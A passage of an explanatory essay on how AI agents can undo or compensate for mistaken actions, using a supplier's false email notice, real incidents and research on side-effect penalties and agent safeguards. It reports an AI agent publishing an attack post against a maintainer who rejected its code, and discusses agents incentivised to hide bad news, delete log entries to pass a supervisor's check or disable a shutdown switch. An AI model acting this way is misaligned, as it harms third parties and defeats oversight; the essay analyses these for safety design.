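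Forwarding makes undoing harder because the number of readers can grow after the agent has acted. A forwarded notice is a new message from A, so recalling the original does not remove it, and the supplier may not know it exists. A can also describe the notice over the phone, which leaves no copy to delete.

If each reader passes the notice on to $m$ new readers on average, three original readers lead to

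$$3\,(1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = \frac{3}{1-m}$$

readers in total, as long as $m$ is below 1. With $m = 0.5$, that makes six. If $m$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, although in practice the audience eventually runs out of new people. Withdrawing the notice after an hour catches on average one and a half of the three originals unread, and so also prevents the copies that those customers would have made. It does nothing about copies of the others.

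A correction has to follow the same path as the notice, but people may be less inclined to pass it on. Suppose all three customers receive the correction, but it travels along only half of the links that carried the notice. It reaches half of the people the customers forwarded the notice to, a quarter of those one step further on, and so on. With $m = 0.5$, four of the six readers eventually see the correction. The other two still believe the notice, and the agent would not think to contact them because they are not the supplier's customers.

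### Reactions that fade and reactions that stay

Time can also work in the agent's favour. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the behaviour they predict, as when loan applicants alter their use of credit cards to suit a bank's scoring model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let people's response depend on how they behaved before as well as on the model's latest version. If $d$ describes the population's previous behaviour and $\theta$ is the new output, one of their examples gives the next behaviour as

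$$\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta) = (1-\delta)\,d + \delta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is how people would eventually behave if the output stayed the same, and $\delta$ is the share of the way they move towards it each time. Suppose $\delta = 0.2$ and people have settled into their normal behaviour. One wrong output moves them 20% of the way to the wrong behaviour. Each correct output afterwards multiplies what is left by 0.8, so ten of them reduce it to $0.2 \times 0.8^{10}$, or about 2%. It never reaches exactly zero, but few suppliers would care about the difference.

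In another example, news reaches different groups at different speeds. The first group reacts to the current output, the second to the one before, and the third to the one before that. A single wrong output affects one group at a time, and by the time the third group reacts to it, the agent has already put out two correct ones. After that, the error has no further effect. An agent that sees new reactions after sending a correction should therefore not conclude that the correction failed.

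Brown and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of recovery. They measure the difference between two populations by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, roughly the least amount of change that turns one into the other. If both populations receive the same output $\theta$, the condition requires that

$$W_1\big(\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta),\, \mathrm{Tr}(d';\theta)\big) \le \varepsilon\, W_1(d,d') \quad \text{with } \varepsilon < 1$$

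Let $d$ be what customers do after a mistake, and $d'$ what they would have done without it. If the agent acts the same way in both cases from then on, the gap between $d$ and $d'$ shrinks by at least the factor $\varepsilon$ each time. The agent doesn't have to withdraw anything, or even know what the customers were like before. This is compatible with perfect recall, because customers may remember the mistake for years and still behave as if it had never happened.

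The condition is strong, and later work on the same problem does not always assume it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows behaviour to depend in any way on the whole history of outputs, so an early mistake may have permanent effects. Even where the condition holds, the temporary harm can be large. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that Brown and colleagues call a strategy optimal if it deploys the single model with the best long-term results, which leaves out what people go through before they settle.

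Signing a contract violates the condition, because the gap between a customer who has signed and one who hasn't does not shrink from one message to the next, however well the agent behaves. Suppose customer A signs with another company for a year if A's alarm ever exceeds 40% of its maximum. With $\delta = 0.2$, successive false notices raise the alarm to 20%, 36% and then 49%. If the agent stops after two notices, ten normal messages bring the alarm down to 4% and the episode is over. A third notice leads A to sign, and A is still bound by the contract after ten normal messages have brought the alarm down to 5%.

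The supplier's agent can respond slowly to a reaction that fades, because ordinary good service will undo most of it. But if the customer reacts only past a certain threshold, the agent has to act before the customer reaches it, and it usually doesn't know where the threshold is. Many events produce both kinds of reaction at once.

### Three documented withdrawals

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account. At 1:07 p.m. New York time, they tweeted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12. US share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes, and KQED cites a Reuters estimate that this wiped $136.5 billion off the value of S&P 500 companies. Oil prices and government bond yields also dropped, and all of these recovered. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013)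 credits the denial with restoring share values within seven minutes.

Twitter suspended the account only after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). On these timings, prices had recovered before the suspension, so the correction seems to have mattered more than the withdrawal. Conditions were unusually good for a correction because traders were watching the news continuously and had money at stake, and the White House could quickly confirm that the president was fine. But individual trades are not reversed when an index recovers. If someone sold at the bottom, the buyer kept the gain unless an exchange cancelled the sale.

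Hawaii's false missile alert was corrected much more slowly. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during an exercise, the state's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones and broadcasters saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. By 8:09 the agency had told the governor that the alert was false (MPR News, 2018), and at 8:10 it began a recall (ABC7 News, *Timeline*, 2018). Yet the FCC, the US communications regulator, found in its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* that the agency made no public announcement until 8:20, when it posted on social media. It took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. The governor passed on the social media announcement at 8:24 and attributed the delay to not knowing his Twitter password.

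In those first 13 minutes, the agency knew there was no missile but didn't tell the public, so people had no reason to doubt the alert. Researchers at UC Irvine found that the anxiety people expressed on Twitter rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear. The agency's silence may not fully explain the rise, since waiting for a missile is frightening in any case. Some people remained more anxious than usual for at least two days after the all-clear, even though they knew they were safe and 35,000 users had shared official corrections.

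Accounts differ on how badly people reacted. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the US Senate on behalf of the regulator that the alert had caused widespread panic, made worse by the delay. Residents surveyed for the University of Georgia's *Don't panic* had mostly looked for information to help them decide what to do.

Many emergency calls failed to connect because the lines were congested, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, and correcting the alert could not undo those failed calls. The head of the agency resigned (Medical Xpress, *Panicked Hawaiians swarmed social media during nuke attack false alarm*, 2019). The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) acknowledged on the day that false alarms can erode public confidence in its warnings. As with the supplier, this loss of trust weakens the next genuine warning, which here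 could be about a real missile.

In the third case, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun in February 2026 because the project required human contributors. A post of about 1,100 words appeared on the agent's website on 11 February, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and speculated about his insecurities. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction from its operator, and 404 Media pointed out that outsiders could not know.

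An apology appeared the same day, but Shambaugh writes that the post was still up afterward. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that the post had been removed, but that its text was still accessible in the website's history on GitHub, which hosted the site, and that the agent's comment linking to the post was still in place. The agent also repeated its complaint in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026).

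By then the story had spread to people who had no part in the dispute. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. It then retracted the article for failing to meet its standards. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state the specific reason for the retraction, because some readers had taken it to mean that the events were in doubt.

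Shambaugh thinks his published account has protected his reputation, "for now". He describes himself as unusually well prepared for such an attack, since he already understood these agents and had the time and expertise to spend hours drafting a reply that day. The agent stayed active for another six days. When its operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, but he asked GitHub not to delete its account, so that a public record would remain. Deleting everything would have brought the website closest to its earlier state, but it would also have removed the best evidence of what had happened while commenters continued to repeat the accusations.

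## Penalties that count effects on other people's prospects

Restoring the agent's website would have done little for Shambaugh, who was worried about his reputation. The supplier's customers care more about getting parts on time than about what is in their mailboxes. Some researchers therefore now ask whether other people can still get what they want, instead of whether the agent can go back. Their methods grew out of one that applies a similar test to the agent itself.

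### What the agent could still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the problem that a designer may give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something that the right goal requires. They therefore penalize actions that change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, which they call its attainable utility. For each extra goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent can expect to collect towards that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

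$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The penalty is usually divided by the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracted from the agent's reward. The extra goals need not resemble the correct goal. In small gridworlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. Relative reachability is a special case in which each extra goal is to be in one particular state.

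The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since it would then be able to achieve more. Penalizing gains would also discourage the supplier's agent from taking over its customers' purchasing systems, whereas a penalty for low guaranteed reachability would encourage the takeover.

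Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because the agent causes side effects if $\lambda$ is too small and, in these gridworlds, never finishes its task if $\lambda$ is above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows any scores in place of the $Q_i$, so a designer could in principle use scores that measure how customers are doing.

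In the original method, every $Q_i$ describes what the agent can do. Suppose customer A leaves because of the notice and pays 30% more for parts elsewhere, while the supplier's agent sells A's share of the stock to a new customer at the usual price. The agent can pursue any goal about stock or revenue just as well as before. If an extra goal such as "deliver to A" were added, the penalty would count A's departure, but only as something the agent can no longer do. The higher price A now pays would not affect the penalty.

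### What other people could still achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own prospects with those of the people who use the same environment after it. A value function $V(s)$ gives the total reward that a person can expect from state $s$ onwards. The agent doesn't know exactly what others want or how they will act, so it works with several possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, its reward is

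$$\alpha_1\, r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its ordinary reward and $\gamma$ a discount factor. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much its own reward and other people's prospects count. The researchers propose three versions of $F$:

- the average of $V(s')$ over the possible value functions;
- the lowest $V(s')$ among them, which guards against rare disasters;
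- the average of $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the initial state, so that the agent loses reward for making people worse off but gains none for making them better off.

The first version was compared with a method in which the agent imagines itself as the next user. In one simulated kitchen, cooking leaves traces of peanut. An agent that imagined itself as the next cook took one step to clean, but the next cook had an allergy and still couldn't cook at all. The agent that considered the next cook's abilities took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook lost nothing. In another kitchen, a tall agent that expected to be the next cook might put the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter cook needed an extra step.

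*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to planning, where an agent either can or cannot reach a goal. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent can no longer reach a goal it could reach before. It has a policy side effect if another agent can no longer reach the goal by following its existing policy, even if a different route remains. For example, A's standing order fails while the database marks A's account as closing, which is a policy side effect. If A can still buy parts by phoning the supplier, there is no goal side effect.

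The planning experiments also show that changing as little as possible can be the wrong aim. In one of twelve test problems, an ordinary plan changed six facts that its goal did not mention, and both of the goals that the researchers tracked for other agents stayed within reach. The plan with the fewest such changes made only two, but it put one of those goals out of reach. In the other problems, fewer changes generally did no harm and sometimes helped. Plans designed to preserve other agents' goals left all of them reachable in every problem except one, where a truck leaks oil that animals can't cross and the truck can clean up only three squares.

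### When prospects depend on what someone has seen

The penalties discussed so far assume that the other agents see everything. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) drops this assumption and classifies the ways an agent can affect people's knowledge. An agent can create false beliefs by telling people something untrue, by doing something they misinterpret, or by changing the world without their noticing. It can leave people ignorant, for example by moving things to places they don't know about. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs. In one example, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed during a pandemic. If his virtual assistant tells him it is open, he may go there and get infected.

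People who see only part of the world act on what they have observed, so the state alone doesn't determine how well they will do. Klassen and colleagues therefore use a value function with two arguments, $V(h,s)$, where $h$ is the history of what the person has observed. The history determines what the person does, and the state determines what happens as a result. When the robot in their experiments finishes its task, it receives

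$$\alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}\big[V(h, s_{t+1})\big]$$

This penalty handles the email example much better than reachability does. Suppose a year's dealings with the supplier are worth 100 to a customer who has heard nothing unusual, 70 to one who has read only the notice and so buys elsewhere at a higher price, and 97 to one who has also read a retraction. Withdrawing the emails and restoring the database brings the unreachability penalty to zero, but $V(h,s)$ is still 30 lower for every customer who read the notice. A retraction reduces that loss to 3 for each customer who reads it, so the value can recover even though, with perfect recall, the history never returns to what it was. A thank-you note leaves the value at 100, so the agent incurs no penalty for it, even though its readers will remember it.

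An agent that doesn't know who has read the notice can use the same numbers. Suppose a customer who reads only the retraction ends up at 98, because it alerts them to a mistake they had missed. If each customer has a 50% chance of having read the notice, the average value is 85 without a retraction and 97.5 with one. Sending the retraction is worthwhile if the chance that a customer has read the notice is above 2/29, or about 7%. This calculation goes beyond the published method, in which the robot sees everything and can work out what the person has observed.

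Left as it is, the added term also rewards the robot for improving people's prospects. Klassen and colleagues suggest an optional cap that removes this incentive by replacing the last term with

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[V(h,s_{t+1})],\; \mathbb{E}[V(\langle\rangle, s_0)]\big)$$

where $\langle\rangle$ is the empty history, so the second quantity is what the person could expect at the start. The position of the cap matters if the value functions stand for different people. Suppose customer A loses 30 while B and C each gain 15. The average is unchanged, so this cap registers no harm. The cap in *Be Considerate* applies to each value function separately and registers an average loss of 10. A supplier that didn't want its agent to pay for one customer's loss with another's gain would need the second version.

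### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the uncapped reward in a small simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. A robot prepares a meal and leaves before a person comes in. The person can't see into closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did. The robot and the person each lose one point for every action they take. The robot weighted the person's expected return about four times as heavily as its own reward ($\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 4.01$).

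The researchers compared a robot using this method with two others: one that had only its ordinary reward, and one that accounted for the person's prospects but assumed the person could see everything. The table shows how many points the person lost because of each robot.

| Experiment | Ordinary reward | Person assumed to see everything | Reward using $V(h,s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
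| B: person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but person checks only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three experiments, the utensils started in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needed both for cooking and didn't know which the person would want. With its ordinary reward, it put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. When it assumed the person could see everything, it used the right-hand cupboard for all the items, which would have been nearer for someone who knew where to look. With $V(h,s)$, it gave up four extra points to return each item to where the person expected to find it.

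Experiment C is reassuring in one respect. The robot's possible value functions were based on the assumption that the person would check the second cupboard if the first was wrong. This person did not, but the mistake did no harm because the robot had restored the earlier arrangement.

In experiment D, the floor is wet but looks dry, and the only warning is a sign that falls over if the robot drives through it. The robot with $V(h,s)$ lost two points by going around the sign. The robot that assumed the person could see everything knocked the sign over, and the person slipped and lost ten points. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith explain in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop version of the work, that a person who could see everything would not need a sign to know that the floor was wet.

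In experiment E, the right-hand cupboard contains expired food that the person doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food but not that it has expired, spends three points getting it and loses another five by falling ill. Only the robot with $V(h,s)$ closed the door. An imagined person who sees everything would learn nothing from an open door, so closing it would be a wasted step. A supplier's agent that assumed its customers see everything would make the same error, counting a false notice as harmless because they could supposedly see that supply was going to continue.

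These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence that it would work outside a simulation. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and computed the value functions from them, so the robot started with most of the information a real agent would lack.

### Whose prospects, and how the agent would know them

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with inaccurate value functions may fail to accommodate people or may harm them. Klassen and colleagues suggest learning these functions from people's behaviour. A supplier's order history shows how customers usually buy, but little about what they do after a notice that supply will end, because such notices are rare. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids learning what others want by projecting the agent's own rewards onto them. This works only if the two sides value similar things.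 An agent that earns its reward by answering emails quickly would learn little about its customers by imagining itself in their place.

Most of these methods also assume that other people act after the agent finishes. The supplier's agent never finishes, so it would never receive a reward given at the end of its task. An agent that could finish might delay finishing to avoid the penalty, although Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it won't if every step has a negative reward, future rewards aren't discounted, and it has a policy that is certain to finish.

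The preprint of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) also reports tests of agents that act at the same time. The first agent receives a share $\alpha_2$ of the second agent's expected reward at every step, while the second follows a fixed policy. Both agents need to make a box, but they share a single key to the factory.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
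|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can never finish. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. Above a weight of 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers the first agent's score by 8 points and raises the second's by 8. A very small weight therefore produces most of the benefit, at least where one agent can block another completely.

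When more people are involved, helping one can hurt another. In another of the group's simulated worlds, an agent can cross someone's garden, walk around it or build a fence. If the agent gives the garden's owner a weight of 1, it walks around. If the weight is 10, it builds the fence, losing 50 points, and a third agent then has to take the longer path as well. The outcome of such conflicts depends on the weights, and the researchers note that appropriate values may be hard to find, partly because different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

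The leaked price limit is a conflict of this kind. The supplier loses exactly what the seller gains, so an agent that weighted the two equally would count the leak as harmless. A separate cap for each party fixes this, because the agent gets no credit for the seller's gain above its starting position, and returning the price to its usual level doesn't count as a loss to the seller.

Recent work shows how easily an assistant can harm someone by helping someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an assistant that serves one user while a bystander pursues goals in the same small gridworld. They measure the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much the bystander's actions affect what happens next:

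$$E = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $A_{0:H-1}$ are the bystander's next $H$ actions and $S_H$ is the state that follows. With two equally likely actions, empowerment is one bit if they lead to different states and zero if they lead to the same state. Reachability can miss a loss of empowerment. If the supplier's agent delivered parts to A every month regardless of what A ordered, A could still end up with parts, but its orders would no longer affect what was delivered.

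The researchers trained assistants in 400 random layouts and compared each with an assistant that moved at random. The trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on what they could do and how they tried to help. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96% when the assistant tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as noise, and 27% when it tried to increase the user's own empowerment. These rates count any drop, however small, so they don't show how much empowerment the bystanders lost.

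Yang and colleagues also tested adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective with equal weight. Of 106 layouts in which helping the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly. A company that paid for such an assistant would have to accept worse service to protect people who were not its customers.

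### The incentive to keep people ignorant

The robot in experiment E protected the person by keeping them from learning something true. Closing the cupboard seems harmless, but the same reward favours concealment whenever the agent predicts that people will do worse if they know more. In the email example, telling customer B about a notice that B never read lowers B's value from 100 to 98, so the agent gets a higher reward if it deletes the notice and says nothing. B might still want to know that the supplier's agent makes such mistakes. In the workshop version, Klassen and colleagues warn of a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

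The cap removes the reward for telling people something useful that they didn't know at the start, but the penalty for upsetting news remains, so the cap doesn't solve this problem. The reward also doesn't account for false beliefs that do people no harm. If a customer wrongly thinks that the supplier is about to move its factory but orders as before, $V(h,s)$ doesn't change, and neither does the agent's reward. Klassen and colleagues note that one might object to false beliefs in themselves, and that their method can't penalize them directly.

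*Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, by Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, gives a planner goals about people's beliefs directly. The planner receives a weighted list of beliefs that are desirable but not essential for people to have, and looks for a plan that reaches its main goal while satisfying as much of the list as possible. A "truth" preference is satisfied if someone correctly believes a given statement. In one test, four agents exchange secrets by making announcements, some of which may be false. Without preferences, the planner found a 4-step plan. With truth preferences, it found an 11-step plan that satisfied 15 of the 16 preferences that it could satisfy at once. In a problem with eight agents, the best plan it found in the time allowed satisfied 37 of 64, although better plans existed.

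A truth preference would penalize the customer's false belief about the factory even though the belief does the customer no harm. In experiment E it could backfire, because the person would learn the truth about the food but remain mistaken about its date. The robot would need some way to communicate both facts. A more serious problem is that, in this planner, a belief counts as true if it matches what the planning agent believes. When the supplier's agent sent the notice, it may have believed that supply would end. A truth preference would then have rewarded it for convincing all three customers. The planner can also aim to create false beliefs. In a test on the four-agent problem, it satisfied 11 of 16 such "misconception" preferences.

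Another approach tries to remove the agent's reason for influencing beliefs at all. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. People's political beliefs are one of their examples. The agent's actions can affect its reward along several causal paths, some of which run through the delicate part. The method cuts those paths out of the calculation. For each possible action $a$, the agent estimates

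$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

which is the reward that $a$ would bring if the delicate part $Z$ developed as it would have done after some default action $\bar a$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control $Z$.

Suppose the supplier's agent earns one point for each contract that a customer renews. A false warning that stocks are running out would raise the chance of renewal from 60% to 90%, and the agent loses 0.01 points for sending it. The warning raises an ordinary agent's expected score by 0.29 points, so the agent sends it. The path-specific objective calculates the expected score as though the warning had no effect on the customer's beliefs. The chance of renewal in that calculation stays at 60%, so sending the warning would lower the expected score by 0.01 points, and the agent doesn't send it.

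Under this method, the agent can still change people's beliefs by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method leads to safe outcomes only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influences are unlikely to do harm. They describe proving stability as an open problem. The three customers' beliefs were not stable in this sense, since one mistaken email led all three to order elsewhere. The calculation also requires a model of how beliefs develop. Experiments alone cannot show how much of an action's effect runs through beliefs, except for effects within a single time step.

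The method removes the incentive to correct a mistake along with the incentive to manipulate, because both work by changing what customers believe. If a retraction raises the chance of renewal from 30% to 58%, the path-specific calculation counts the cost of sending it but not that gain. In experiment E, a robot that treated the person's beliefs as delicate would leave the cupboard open, and in experiment D it would drive through the sign. The supplier would therefore need a separate rule requiring the agent to correct its mistakes.

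## Weaker definitions of undoing and how agent safeguards use them

A rule that requires an agent to correct its mistakes has to specify when a correction is good enough. Requiring the agent to restore exactly what existed before is too strict, because it can't make customers forget what they have read. Planning researchers and database engineers developed weaker standards for other purposes, and designers of safeguards now use similar ones to decide which actions an agent may take without asking.

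### A state at least as good

Daum and colleagues observe that getting back to exactly the earlier state is sometimes impossible and also unnecessary. They therefore define a weaker property called rectifiability. In STRIPS, where states are sets of true facts, an action taken in state $s$ is rectifiable if some sequence of further actions leads to a state $s''$ with

$$s'' \supseteq s$$

An action is rectifiable if the agent can make everything that was true before it true again, even if other facts are then true as well. Rewinding a film, the earlier example of an action that no plan can undo, is rectifiable. The only fact it makes false is that the counter stands at zero, and the agent can reset the counter. In a model of operations for managing cloud servers, Daum and colleagues found that creating a group of servers that grows automatically was also rectifiable but not undoable.

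The reasoning is that in simple planning problems no action or goal requires a fact to be false. Extra facts therefore do no harm, and any plan that worked from $s$ also works from $s''$.

Under rectifiability, the agent's mistake with the email strangely counts as rectified as soon as the agent makes it. All four facts in the sixteen-state model are false before the mistake, so $s$ is the empty set, which is a subset of every set. A modeller can improve on this by replacing the fact "account closing" with "account open", which the mistake makes false. The agent then has to restore the database, but it can leave the notice in all three mailboxes.

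To make the customers' knowledge count, the modeller would have to add a fact such as "A has not heard about the notice". No action could make that fact true again while A remembers the notice, so the email would no longer be rectifiable. If the modeller added the opposite of every fact in this way, one state could contain another only if the two were identical, and rectifiability would be the same as exact restoration.

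The assumption that extra facts never hurt often fails when those facts are about what people know. The steel seller who received the supplier's internal note still knows everything it knew before, plus the contents of the note. Under the assumption, this state is at least as good as the earlier one, yet the supplier pays $20 a tonne more. Passwords and exam questions also stop being useful once certain people know them.

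### Compensation

Databases usually handle failure by saving the data before a transaction and restoring it if something goes wrong. This doesn't work for a transaction that lasts for weeks and involves other companies. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. *A trace semantics for long-running transactions* (Butler, Hoare and Ferreira, 2005) explains that a saga splits the long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action. If one of the smaller transactions fails, the system runs the compensating actions for all the completed ones in reverse order.

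Their example is a company processing an order. It deducts the goods from its stock records, then books a courier and packs the items while it checks the customer's credit. If the credit check fails, the company cancels the courier, unpacks whatever it has packed, and adds the goods back to the stock records.

A compensation only has to restore "an acceptable approximation" of the earlier state. If a bookshop has charged a customer for a book that turns out to be out of print, it can refund the money and send a letter of apology, though the letter was not part of the earlier state. According to Colombo and Pace's *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a compensation leaves evidence of the error, unlike a rollback, which leaves no evidence of the action or its reversal. Even if a bank charges no fee, an account that has sent a sum and received it back differs from one that was never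 involved in a transfer.

The supplier's mistake fits this scheme fairly well. The agent emailed the customers and then marked their accounts as closing, so it would first reopen the accounts and then send the corrections. That way, a customer who reads the correction and checks the account will find it open. A customer who has already ordered elsewhere needs more than a correction, perhaps an offer to pay the cancellation fee.

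But in a saga, the programmer who writes the compensations decides what is acceptable. The supplier may be satisfied once its customers expect deliveries again, but a customer who spent a day looking for another source of parts may not be.

In their proofs, Butler, Hoare and Ferreira treat an action followed by its compensation as though neither had happened. They concede that this is unrealistic and recommend that engineers make sure failures with less desirable compensations are rare. That advice matters for email because the damage adds up. In the earlier example, one notice and its retraction lowered a customer's trust in the supplier from 90% to 47%, and a second pair would lower it further.

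### Equivalence for a chosen observer

Another approach is to test whether observers can tell the difference. Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, use this test to repair an agent's session after part of its software crashes. A new process rebuilds the session from a shared record, and the rebuilt session must be observationally equivalent to the old one, meaning that no observer in its surroundings can tell the two apart. Their system kept every session in 197 tasks with one deliberate crash each.

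If $\Pi_o(s)$ stands for everything that observer $o$ can see in state $s$, an action is undone for $o$ once the world reaches a state $s''$ with

$$\Pi_o(s'') = \Pi_o(s)$$

After the withdrawal, this holds for a clerk at the supplier who sees only whether accounts are open, and for customer B, who never opened the notice. It doesn't hold for customer A, who read it. An observer's memory is part of what they can see, so for someone with perfect recall, the test is only whether they ever noticed anything.

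The test's result therefore depends heavily on which observers are chosen. B may be unable to tell the difference on Monday but hear about the notice from A on Tuesday, so the list of observers should also include anyone who might talk to B. The test can also reward an agent for hiding its mistakes. If the chosen observer is the manager who supervises the agent, the agent could pass by deleting the log entries that record its mistake.

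### Holding the message back

An agent can also avoid the problem by delaying its message. Colombo and Pace describe a bookshop processing an order. Until its computer system contacts anyone outside, the shop controls everything involved and can restore the earlier state. Once it places an order with a shipping agent, it no longer can, because it cannot restore the shipping agent's records.

If the supplier's mail system had held the notice in a queue for two hours, the agent would have found its mistake after one hour and deleted all three messages before they were sent. The agent would also have had to hold the database change, because that change may cancel a delivery. No customer would have known anything, so the agent would have achieved exact restoration, but only by undoing the preparations for sending an email.

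A longer hold catches more mistakes. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes come to light within an hour, at a constant rate. A hold of $h$ hours then catches a share of

$$1 - 2^{-h}$$

which is 50% for one hour, 75% for two and 94% for four. The price is that every correct email is late by the same amount, including answers to urgent questions and corrections of earlier mistakes. A hold also catches nothing if the supplier learns of its mistakes only when customers complain. Colombo and Pace point out that it may not be reasonable to keep a long process from interacting with the outside world until it has finished. Holding back works best for messages that nobody is waiting for, and only if someone or something checks them in the meantime.

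### How three systems classify a sent email

Designers of safeguards for AI agents have to choose among these standards, and three systems from 2026 made different choices.

The most lenient comes from Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*. They want users to be able to change their instructions while an agent is working. If a user who asked for an indoor dinner decides on an outdoor barbecue, the agent has to work out which of its completed steps it can keep. They sort actions into four classes:

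- idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the world;
- reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse;
- compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can lead to a state that is acceptable under the new instructions;
- irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, have neither.

They put a sent email in the compensable class because the agent can send a correction. This makes sense for their purpose, which is to judge whether the agent can still satisfy its user. After a correction, it often can. The definition doesn't depend on the recipient's view.

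Zhai and colleagues also state that an agent can always roll back its "epistemic state". They mean only the agent's own context and beliefs, which it can roll back by cutting off the end of its text record. It can't do this to the customers' beliefs, which are part of the outside world. To plan its next steps, the agent also needs to know the state of the world after its compensations. That includes whether A believed the correction, which the agent can't look up as it would a booking.

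Their method, the Revision Absorber, finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions. It goes back to just before that step, compensates for what followed and replans from there. As written, the algorithm compensates for all later compensable steps, even those that don't conflict with the new instructions. If the agent had sent A a correct invoice after the mistaken notice, the algorithm would retract the invoice too, giving A another reason to doubt the supplier's emails.

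Tests of the method used the language model DeepSeek-V3 on three kinds of task, including event planning. Each test introduced a change that contradicted the first compensable step. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Average score | Completed steps discarded per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
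| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

The difference in quality between the Revision Absorber and a complete restart was too small to distinguish from chance, so the method saved a lot of work with little or no loss of quality. This is good evidence that the method reduces wasted work, but it is no evidence that a correction makes up for an email already sent, because the tools were simulated. The scoring model read the text of the emails, but no recipient had to decide whether to believe them.

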